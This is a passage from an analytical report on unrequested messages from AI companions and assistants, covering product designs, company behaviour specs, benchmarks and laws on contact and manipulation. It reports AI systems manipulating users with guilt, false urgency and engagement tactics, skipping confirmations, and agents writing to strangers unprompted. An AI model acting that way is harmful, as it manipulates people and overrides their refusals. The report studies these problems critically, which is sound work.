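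The add-on dylan-heartbeat sends its model's output to the user as a notification unless the output includes an explicit no-action marker. If the model wrote "It's late, so I'll leave her alone" without the marker, the user would receive that sentence.

An unwanted message has a different explanation in each system. In Sentient, the developer's checks didn't cover the situation. In GAIA, the model didn't follow its instructions. In dylan-heartbeat, the software may be working as its developer designed it. The recipient can't tell which of these happened, so she doesn't know whether to change a setting, reword an instruction or stop using the program.

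Companions do not always have looser limits than assistants. Miru's code checks whether the user has been active recently before it delivers a message, and pulse has a quiet mode that users can switch on. OpenClaw, an assistant, combines limits in code with a prompt. Its optional recurring check runs only when the user has been idle and its checklist has something on it, and the prompt for that check includes an instruction to stay silent if no action would be useful.

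Feng and colleagues recommend that programs send nothing unless the model explicitly decides to write. This simple change would fix the worst fault in dylan-heartbeat, which is that muddled model output can lead it to send a message when it shouldn't. With the change, muddled output would instead lead it to miss a message it should send, which is the better mistake for most messages.

### Four things that can happen to a "no"

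The projects also differ in what they do when a user turns something down.

| Project | What the user's "no" becomes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O | A cooldown: the next invitation to play a mini-game waits longer | The invitations resume when the time is up |
| Leon | A lasting rule: similar suggestions come less often and further apart | A model first decides whether the reply was a refusal, and may misread it |
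| GAIA | An instruction: the prompt asks the model not to repeat declined offers | The refusal holds only while the model obeys |
| Miru | A note in a relationship record | The note may affect later messages, and the researchers found no code that shows it to the user |

A cooldown suits an invitation to a game, since someone who doesn't want to play on Tuesday may want to on Friday. It is a poor response to "stop writing to me about money", because it treats a refusal as a postponement. N.E.K.O's longer wait applies only to game invitations, although separate code keeps the companion quiet after the user says goodbye.

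Leon's rule lasts, as most people expect a refusal to, but it depends on how the model interprets the user's reply. A developer could avoid much of the risk of misinterpretation by adding two buttons, "not now" and "never", so that users classify their own answers. The model would then have to interpret only typed replies.

GAIA's instruction may work nearly all the time, but the user can't tell beforehand when it will fail. If she refused a subject because it upsets her, one failure is enough to upset her.

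Miru's method is the hardest to defend. Suppose the record includes a note that the user "pulled away when I asked about her day". A model that reads this might write less often, or it might try a gentler approach the next morning. Even if the note is accurate, it doesn't require the companion to leave her alone.

Feng and colleagues want programs to store refusals as configured rules, and people to be able to inspect and correct the records a system keeps about them. They don't ask users to read everything, because some of the women they interviewed chose not to look at their companions' diaries or letters. But they want actions that reach beyond the relationship, such as purchases, public posts and messages to other people, to stay open to inspection, however private the companion's own writing is.

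### The limits on dots and Duet

OpenAI limits the background research that its dots do between assignments. According to the company's help page, quoted by Search Engine Journal, a dot may read the sources its user has given it access to and keep notes for itself. Its research tools give it no direct way to message other people, change anything in connected apps, or operate a browser or computer. Users can write Custom Rules that give a dot more or less freedom to act alone, but neither those rules nor the dot can remove the limits on research.

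These limits mainly protect outsiders and the user's files. A dot can't read about a famous programmer and email him thanks in the same unprompted step. But the quoted list includes messages to other people and not to the user, so it doesn't stop a dot from telling its user too much.

The settings help somewhat. A user can tap the dot's profile to see what it is working on and what it is watching in the background, and can delete unwanted tasks. Memory was harder to control at launch. According to Search Engine Journal, users could not view or edit individual memories, and disconnecting an app stopped new access but did not erase what the dot had already saved. A user who disconnected her email to stop hearing about bills might therefore still have heard about a bill already saved in the dot's notes. Users could clear memories only by resetting the dot, which also deleted their conversations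 and scheduled tasks. OpenAI has since announced a Privacy Center for managing what dots can access and do.

A company can also change a default that users rely on. At launch, the enterprise beta of Dots was off until a workspace turned it on, but Dots are now on by default for enterprise customers.

Purchases have the strictest control. A dot can check out with ChatGPT Wallet, but the user reviews and approves every purchase, and Wallet hides the card details from both the dot and the shop. Hiding the details is especially reliable because the model never has a card number to misuse.

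OpenAI refers readers to a dots system card for its tests of these protections. The updates listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which collects system cards, include cards for several other recent products but not for dots. The announcement gives one example of a protection, in which a dot drafts an email and waits for approval to send it. It reports no test results and mentions no test of how often a dot writes to its own user without good reason.

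Claude Duet relies more openly on its own judgement. Users can tell it what to report and how often, but it decides what needs attention between morning briefs. Anthropic admits that Duet can misjudge urgency.

Those errors can cause needless interruptions or missed warnings. Duet might interrupt someone because a marketing email says "final notice", or it might mistake a real disconnection notice for an advert and hold it until the morning brief or never show it. A cap on messages would limit needless interruptions but could make missed warnings worse, since a false alarm might use up the day's allowance.

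### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The revised document is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

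Respect for autonomy isn't enough to decide whether to send an alert. Telling a customer about her internet bill helps her understand and choose, while leaving her alone to write her book helps her act on a choice she has already made. The more detailed guidance is more useful, and Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the changes to it in his newsletter, thezvi.

The Spec covers cases where the model predicts what a user would want on reflection. The model may point out consequences she has overlooked and help her think, but it should not treat its prediction of her eventual choice "as a decision the user has already made". For example, an assistant that predicts a customer would prefer a cheaper plan can tell her about the plan but can't switch her to it on that basis.

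Another passage deals with people who set rules for themselves. Suppose a user has told GPT not to let her order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. GPT should check with her first, and order the cake if she says she wants it despite her rule. By the same reasoning, the woman who turned off her companion's messages to sleep better could get one only if she expressly asked for it.

Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this, at least by making a rule inconvenient to undo. This is easy to do in code. The companion app could offer a setting that delays turning the messages back on until the next morning. This would respect the choice she made while rested, and if she had truly changed her mind, she would miss at most one night's conversation.

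Under the revised Spec, GPT also shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. If a user has barred an assistant from texting her, for example, it shouldn't ask another agent to text her. GPT should also check with the user when it finds a new opportunity she might want. This is meant to leave decisions to her, but each check is another message, and she could end up with many of them.

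Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of GPT helping someone compare job offers. GPT may use a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets her correct it. A message the assistant sends first, such as a bill alert, could do the same by adding "You told me you were trying to spend less." If she had said this only about one bad month, she could correct the assistant before it wrote again.

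#### Whose goals the model serves

OpenAI promises, under the heading "No other objectives", to optimise its models for the benefit of users and not for revenue. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which OpenAI published in March, before the revision, acknowledges that such commitments go beyond behaviour that anyone can measure directly.

The promise is hard to check for unrequested messages, because "How did the interview go?" reads the same whether a company trained its model to be considerate or to bring people back. An outsider would need to know what OpenAI rewarded in training and how the people who schedule its notifications measure success. Even if the model was not trained to increase revenue, those people could still send its messages at whatever hour produces the most visits.

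The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a broader commitment, which rules out using the company's models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the revision left these red lines unchanged. They apply most clearly to political or commercial campaigns. It is less clear whether they would also cover an AI companion's guilt-inducing greeting, although such a greeting would certainly be "scaled" if it went to a million people.

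In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues write that Claude should not try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. They want people to return to Claude because it does them good, as a caring friend would, and not because they feel compelled. Claude may appeal to a person's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it should not exploit psychological weaknesses. Businesses that build on Claude can narrow what it does but may not have it manipulate their users, for example through false urgency.

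In the six messages about one bill, these rules exclude the false deadline and the companion's claim to have waited all day. They also give a test for doubtful cases, which is that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. Few senders would be comfortable telling a customer that they sent her an offer late on Sunday because she was lonely.

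But Claude can apply that test only to what it knows. Suppose it writes an honest description of the $62 plan at noon, and the app's code holds the message until the customer seems tired. Claude has followed every rule in the constitution, but the customer still receives the timed offer. To prevent this, someone has to inspect the scheduling code. Code can stop a message at midnight, but it can't easily detect a guilt trip in the wording.

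Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models do not always behave that way. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, and Anthropic admits something similar about Claude.

### What the tests measure

OpenAI has tested whether its models ask for confirmation before acting. GPT 5.5, released in April 2026, scored 94% on confirmations overall and almost 100% on those for financial transactions and high-stakes communications, according to thezvi's *GPT 5.5*.

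A general score of 94% would still be low for a control that people rely on every day. If an assistant took ten actions a day that needed confirmation, and had an independent 6% chance of skipping each confirmation, it would skip at least one on nearly half of all days. The test cases may be harder than ordinary use, so the score in ordinary use could be much higher. An approval gate in code doesn't depend on this score, provided the developer has put every such action behind it.

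Such tests don't measure restraint in contacting people, because each request for approval is a message and a model could raise its score by asking for approval for everything.

Three public benchmarks address manipulation and autonomy more directly. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts designed to elicit six kinds of manipulative design, including "user retention", defined as fostering a false sense of friendship. Other language models judged the answers. On average, the 14 chatbots tested showed the targeted behaviour in 48% of cases. The highest rate for user retention was 97%, from Meta's Llama 3 70B.

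In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) tested how models respond to people who treat them as companions. They used 368 prompts and classified each answer by whether it encouraged companionship, kept a boundary or did neither. All four models encouraged companionship much more often than they kept boundaries. Someone who holds the relationship view might not fault every such answer, since the user may want a warm reply.

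*HumanAgencyBench*, by Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), scores AI models on six habits that support a person's control over her life, such as asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to her and keeping social boundaries. The researchers found low to moderate support overall. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding manipulation of the user's values, so a buyer who looked only at the total score would miss the result most relevant to this report.

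These results come from models that their developers have since replaced. Even with newer models, all three benchmarks would score only replies to a user who writes first. Staying silent is never an option, so the benchmarks don't test whether a companion messages its user at bad times, such as the middle of the night.

Some studies evaluate how AI systems decide whether to speak. The PRISM evaluation counted false alarms and missed chances to help, and Xuan and colleagues measured whether an assistant chose acceptable moments. Neither study tested whether a system used guilt or false urgency to bring someone back, or whether it still respected a refusal a week later.

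A better test would run the whole product, with its timer, code and settings, for two simulated weeks. On some days the inbox would contain a brake recall, on others a $15 price rise, and on most days nothing of interest. The simulated user would decline one kind of message on the third day and ignore another. Researchers could then count the unnecessary messages, the important messages the product failed to send, and the messages of a kind the user had already declined. They could also repeat the test without the code limits to see how much of the restraint came from the model.

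### A contact policy for the internet bill

The customer's standing permission covers regular household bills that rise by more than $5 a month. The policy below would make her assistant keep to it. The numbers are illustrative, and she could change them.

| Rule | What applies it | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Send nothing unless the model supplies the provider, both prices and a link to each bill | Code | A stray remark reaches her phone |
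| Compare the new price with the last one she knew about, not with last month's | Code | A bill creeps up by $4 at a time and never triggers an alert |
| Put all alerts in one notification at 8 a.m., and send none if there is no news | Code | Alerts interrupt meetings, or an empty message brings her back to the app |
| Write the same day if she would otherwise miss a date for cancelling or disputing the charge, but never during meetings or between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. | The model finds the date, and code checks the hour | The morning notification comes too late to be useful |
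| Send at most one same-day alert a week | Code | The model treats every date as urgent |
| Mention each increase once | Code | The assistant takes her silence as a reason to write again |
| Offer the buttons "Ignore this" and "Stop bill alerts", and apply "stop" to every channel and every agent acting for her | Code | A model misreads her refusal, or a text replaces the blocked notification |
| State the prices, the contract terms and the reason for writing, with no hints or claimed feelings | The model, from a fixed template | The alert becomes a teaser or a guilt trip |
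| Change her plan only after she approves the provider, price and contract length, and ask again if any of them changes | Code | She finds herself in a two-year contract |
| Keep a list, open to her, of what the assistant sent, what it held back and why | Code | Nobody can find out why a message came |

Suppose the provider's email arrives at 10 a.m. and the assistant next runs at 1 p.m., while the customer is in a meeting. The model finds that the price has risen from $60 to $75 and that there is no deadline for objecting. The program therefore waits until 8 a.m. the next day to notify her, which costs her about 40 cents. The message tells her that her bill has risen by $15, that the provider offers a $62 plan with a two-year contract, and that she asked to hear about increases above $5.

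If she puts the phone down without answering, the assistant drops the subject and mentions this bill again only if the price goes above $80. If she asks for the $62 plan, the program shows her the contract length beside the approval button. If the provider raises the offer to $64 before the switch goes through, her approval no longer counts and the assistant has to ask again.

The rule about same-day alerts is the easiest to exploit, because a seller could write "offer ends at midnight" in every email. The rule therefore covers only deadlines for cancelling or disputing a charge. The customer will sometimes miss a real bargain that expires overnight, but she may accept that in exchange for an uninterrupted evening.

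The policy also does not cover the brake recall. She could separately permit safety notices at any hour, and the program could check her car against the manufacturer's recall list before waking her, so that an email containing the word "urgent" would not be enough on its own.

No list covers every danger. If a neighbour emailed the user at ten at night to report a smell of gas outside her house, the code would hold the message until morning, even if the model had identified it as urgent. The user could allow for this by giving the model one override a month, for when someone appears to be in danger. The program would count the overrides and record the reason for each. If the model misused one, for example to announce a discount on a television, the user could withdraw the permission.

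## What the law requires

Most of that contact policy would be voluntary. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has a general law on AI-initiated contact. The rules on unwanted calls and marketing long predate language models, and newer laws deal with manipulation or AI companions. Whether any of these rules covers a message depends on its channel, its content and often the recipient's age.

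### Calls in an artificial voice

The strictest American rule on contact is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which forbids calls to homes in "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without "the prior express consent of the called party", with some exceptions. It also protects mobile phones. On 8 February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices are artificial under the Act, as Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024) explains. The rule applies even if a person on the line is controlling the voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024).

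Suppose an AI assistant phones a customer about her internet bill. If she gave it her number for that purpose, she has consented to the call. But telemarketing requires written consent, so the assistant may need that too if it recommends a $62 plan. A call warning her that her brakes are faulty might need no consent, because the law makes an exception for emergencies.

The act can also protect people who have never used an assistant. If an assistant phones a restaurant's landline to book a table, the rule on artificial voices generally doesn't apply. If the owner takes bookings on her mobile, the call needs her consent, although she may have given it by advertising the number for bookings. A person who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

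The FCC's ruling carries less weight than it did in 2024 because the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that district courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the act. Most judges would probably still agree that a synthetic voice is artificial. It is easier to dispute the FCC's position, mentioned in Wilson Sonsini's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Are Artificial Under the TCPA*, that "calls" include text messages.

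### Texts and emails in the United States

The rule on artificial voices doesn't cover text messages, because they have no voice. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024) stresses that the ruling doesn't require consent for using AI to write text. The act separately restricts automatic dialling systems, but in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Supreme Court limited these to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. An assistant doesn't need such a generator to text its own user. Notifications inside an app aren't phone calls, so the law regulates voice calls much more strictly than the channels that assistants use most.

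American law allows unsolicited email. Under the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, a commercial email must identify its sender honestly and offer a way to refuse further messages, and the sender must honour a refusal within ten business days. A user can therefore let her dot email possible customers without asking them first, as long as it stops when they object.

The act would not have stopped the Christmas email to Rob Pike, because the email wasn't commercial. These laws also don't cover published articles such as the one about Scott Shambaugh. He might have a defamation claim, but he would first have to find out whom to sue.

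### Marketing under the ePrivacy Directive

In the EU, by contrast, Article 13 of the 2002 ePrivacy Directive allows automated calls and electronic mail, including text messages, "for the purposes of direct marketing" only to people who have given prior consent. Without this consent, companies may still send electronic mail to existing customers about their own similar products, provided that customers can easily object when they hand over their contact details and again in every message.

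The consent rule in Article 13 applies only to marketing, although the article's heading refers to unsolicited communications. An alert that gives the customer her old and new prices promotes nothing, so Article 13 doesn't require her consent. If the assistant's maker is paid to recommend the $62 plan, the alert becomes marketing for another company. The exception for a company's own products wouldn't cover it, and the maker would need consent specific enough to include such offers. Tapping "turn on proactive messages" might not be specific enough.

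Messages that bring people back to an app are harder to classify. In *Inteligo Media* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Romanian legal news site that sent a daily email to people with free accounts. The email summarised new legislation and linked to the site's articles, but readers could open only a limited number without paying. The court treated the email as direct marketing even though it was informative, and accepted that the exception for customers could cover people with free accounts.

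A court could reason in the same way about an AI companion's greeting if the app sells the user a subscription once her free messages run out. The company might not need prior consent, but a "thinking of you" message would have to include a way to opt out of further messages. This argument is strongest for texts and emails. Push notifications less clearly count as electronic mail, because lawmakers wrote the definition for messages stored in a network or on a device until someone collects them.

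Article 13 wouldn't have protected Pike either, since a thank-you note isn't marketing. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This would help the recipient understand what is writing to him, but it wouldn't give him a right not to be contacted.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

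Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies to any channel and doesn't depend on whether a message is marketing. It has been in force since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers a system only if all of these are true:

- **Technique:** the system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
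- **Distortion:** the technique aims at materially distorting someone's behaviour, or does so in fact, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". As a result she makes a decision she would not otherwise have made.
- **Harm:** this causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret these words, though only the Court of Justice can settle what the words mean. The Commission accepts that a technique can be manipulative even if nobody at the company intended it, for instance because the system learned it in training. An algorithm that learns to use false deadlines because they get more replies can therefore count as manipulative. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, whether it builds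 up over time, and how vulnerable the people affected are.

#### The false deadline

Telling a customer that "the $62 plan closes in one hour" is a deceptive technique if the plan has no closing date. It also distorts her behaviour if she signs at once when she would otherwise have compared plans. If she would have found one for $55 a month, the lie costs her $168 over the two-year contract. That is probably not a significant harm for most people, so the ban might not apply. The same lie about a loan secured on her home could easily meet the standard.

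She has a much simpler complaint under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Its list of practices that are always unfair includes falsely stating that an offer is available only for a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision, so she wouldn't have to show that the harm was significant. The older law protects her better against this message than the AI Act does.

#### "I have been waiting for you all day"

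It is less clear that the companion's greeting uses a banned technique. Its claim is false, but it won't deceive everyone. A regulator could instead argue that the greeting is manipulative because it uses guilt to get the user to open the app. That argument would be stronger if records showed that the company had tested the greeting and kept it because it brought people back.

The regulator would have to show that guilt appreciably impaired the user's decision to open the app and that she would not have opened it otherwise. One evening's conversation is hardly significant harm. If the companion sends guilt-inducing messages every night for months, and the user loses sleep and stops seeing her friends, the harm could be serious enough. But the regulator would have to separate the effect of the messages from whatever had already made her lonely. A trial would help with this, but nobody appears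 to have run one.

Article 5(1)(b), which also requires material distortion and significant harm, bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The timed offer exploits the customer's tiredness and loneliness on a Sunday night, which fit none of these categories well.

### California's companion laws

*Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet "a user's social needs" and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. The law probably doesn't cover an assistant that only monitors its user's bills, but it may cover a general-purpose one that also chats about the user's life.

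A company must tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it human. The company must also have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must tell her that she is talking to AI, take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images, and remind her at least every three hours to take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

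None of these duties limits how often an AI companion may message a user first. The break reminder applies to "continuing" interactions, so a companion could message a teenager six times a day and talk with her for twenty minutes each time without having to send the reminder.

According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier draft of the law required reasonable steps to stop AI companions from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The final law omits this clause, which would have covered many messages meant to bring people back, adults as well as children.

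#### Notifications off for children

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 following conversations with ChatGPT. From 1 July 2027, companies that let children use AI companions must turn off push notifications for those children by default, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Only a parent with a linked account can turn them on. A company that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the same default to everyone, and may change it only for a user it actually knows is not a child.

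Adam's Law also requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from suggesting that a child "needs to return frequently", claiming that it can feel emotion, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. A message such as "I have been waiting for you all day" would be difficult to defend under these rules. Penalties can reach $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

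The rule on notifications is easy to check because a setting is either on or off. But the law doesn't define push notifications, so a company could argue that a companion's text or WhatsApp message isn't one, even though it arrives on the same phone. The limits on what a companion may tell a child would still apply to the text, so a plain message like "Hi, how was school?" is the most likely to be allowed.

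Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its requirements don't apply until July, as National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains. The part that deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors applies from January. For the six months in between, California will no longer require break reminders for minors and will not yet require companies to turn off notifications. Companies can keep the reminders voluntarily, and the general duty to disclose that a companion is artificial remains.

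### Washington's ban on prompting minors to return

Washington State has addressed unrequested contact most directly. From 1 January 2027, its law on AI companions will require companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" if they know that a user is a minor or direct the companion at minors. The first technique listed in the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) is "reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship".

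The law bars prompting minors to return, but only for those purposes. A companion may remind a fifteen-year-old about tomorrow's history test, but it may not write "I'm here if you want to talk about your day" to bring her back for company. The law's wording also seems to prohibit a nightly reminder to chat with the companion, even if she scheduled the reminder herself.

Washington's list also bans simulated loneliness, guilt or abandonment, but only in response to a user who indicates that she wants to end a conversation, use the app less or delete her account. This fits several of the replies to farewells that De Freitas studied. If the companion claims to be lonely the next afternoon, it isn't responding to a goodbye, so a regulator would have to rely on the ban on prompting her to return, or on the general wording before the list. A hint that the companion has one more thing to say expresses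 no distress, and the closest item on the list is the ban on statements designed to discourage breaks.

Washington's definition of a companion is broader than California's because it doesn't mention social needs. A productivity assistant loses its exemption if it sustains a relationship and produces messages likely to elicit emotional responses. An assistant with a long memory and a friendly manner might do both, so the law could apply to it even if it isn't sold as a friend.

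A violation of Washington's companion chatbot law counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection law, and Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* notes that individuals can sue. But the consumer protection law lets them sue only for injury to their business or property, a limit that doesn't apply to the attorney general. A family could probably claim for purchases a chatbot had pressured a child into making, but would find it harder to claim for the child's distress.

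Oregon enacted a similar law, SB 1546, a week after Washington, according to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). Both laws take effect on the same day. In *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), Morgan Lewis warns businesses that complying with SB 243 won't be enough in either state, partly because of the new limits on manipulative engagement.

### China's rules on human-like services

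China's Interim Measures took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public sustained emotional interaction, according to the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Work assistants are exempt, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. The rules would therefore cover a companion's greeting but not a bill alert from an ordinary assistant.

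China's rules aim to curb emotional dependency on AI companions, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). Platforms must detect emotional distress, intervene in a crisis and limit excessive use. These duties protect adults as well as minors, whereas the American state laws apply most of their limits on engagement only to minors.

Article 19 of the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* requires providers to offer "convenient means for users to exit", according to Digital Policy Alert. This is relevant to companions that try to keep people talking when they say goodbye, though a provider might argue that its exit button still works while the companion protests. Exiting also ends only the current conversation, so it doesn't by itself stop the companion from sending a message the next day. The duty to limit excessive use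 gives regulators a better basis for objecting to a companion that repeatedly prompts people to return.

### Inquiries and proposals

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, develop characters, and test for harm to children before and after release.

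The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders imposed no new limits on messages, and such studies can be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. Answers to the newer orders could still be more useful than any outside test, because companies know how they choose their messages and what happens when they stop sending them.

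The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act would deal with manipulative and addictive design in consumer services generally. The Commission reviewed existing consumer law in 2024, held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before it becomes law, so nobody has any rights under the act as of December 2026.

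### How the laws cover the four kinds of contact

The table shows how these laws apply to the kinds of contact described at the beginning. "Consumer law" means the EU directive on unfair practices and the American ban on unfair or deceptive acts.

| Contact | Rules on calls and marketing | Rules on manipulation | Companion laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reminder the user scheduled | Her request normally supplies consent, and a plain reminder isn't marketing | Consumer law applies if the wording misleads her | Washington may bar a minor's reminder to return for company from January 2027 |
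| An unrequested alert or greeting | US: artificial-voice calls need consent, but most app notifications don't. EU: marketing needs consent unless the customer exception applies | Consumer law covers false claims. The AI Act also requires significant harm | California turns off push notifications for children by default from July 2027. Adults in the US get mainly disclosure |
| A message to keep a user or bring her back | The same rules. In the EU, it may count as marketing if it leads to a paid service | The same rules, with more room to argue that the technique is manipulative | Washington restricts it for minors from January 2027. China requires an easy exit and limits on excessive use |
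| An agent's message to a stranger | US: artificial-voice calls to homes and mobiles need consent, and commercial emails an opt-out. EU: marketing to individuals needs consent | Consumer law helps mainly if the agent is selling something. The AI Act can apply if the other conditions are met | These laws mainly protect the companion's own users |

### Whether existing consumer law is enough

Some industry groups would rather see governments enforce existing laws. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that TechNet, which represents technology companies, took this position on children's online safety. TechNet had also objected to the overlap between SB 1119 and SB 243, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. This objection has some force because legislators created a six-month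 gap between the two laws by replacing rules that were less than a year old.

Consumer law also has the advantage of being general. A false deadline is deceptive whether it comes from a salesman, a website or a language model, and the FTC can act against it without deciding what counts as a companion. New definitions can be hard to apply. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, told Washington's legislators in *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) that their bill was too vague and asked for objective requirements based on concrete product features. A company may well struggle to tell "excessive praise" from ordinary encouragement.

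This argument supports precise rules more than it supports having none. California's default for notifications is the kind of concrete requirement that Reason asked for. A general ban on deception would not have produced it, because an honest notification can still wake a child at midnight.

US law may not protect an adult who loses an evening to messages from an AI system. To show that a practice is unfair, the Federal Trade Commission must prove a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. A company can argue that a lost evening isn't a substantial injury and that the user could have switched off the messages. EU law comes closer to covering this case. It applies to practices that distort a "transactional decision", and in 2021 the European Commission advised that this can include a decision to keep using a service, so the user may not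 need to have bought anything. But the practice must still be misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair, and twenty polite, accurate messages in an evening might not be.

Strangers get the least protection from consumer law and companion laws. Consumer law mostly governs traders who deal with consumers, and companion laws govern services that deal with their users. Pike was neither a customer nor a user, so he fell largely outside both. A narrow rule could fill much of this gap without banning fan mail. It would require anyone who lets an agent write to strangers to give them a working way to refuse further messages, and one refusal would bind every agent acting for the same operator. CAN-SPAM already gives people a right to refuse commercial email, so legislators would mainly need to extend that right to messages from agents that have nothing to sell.
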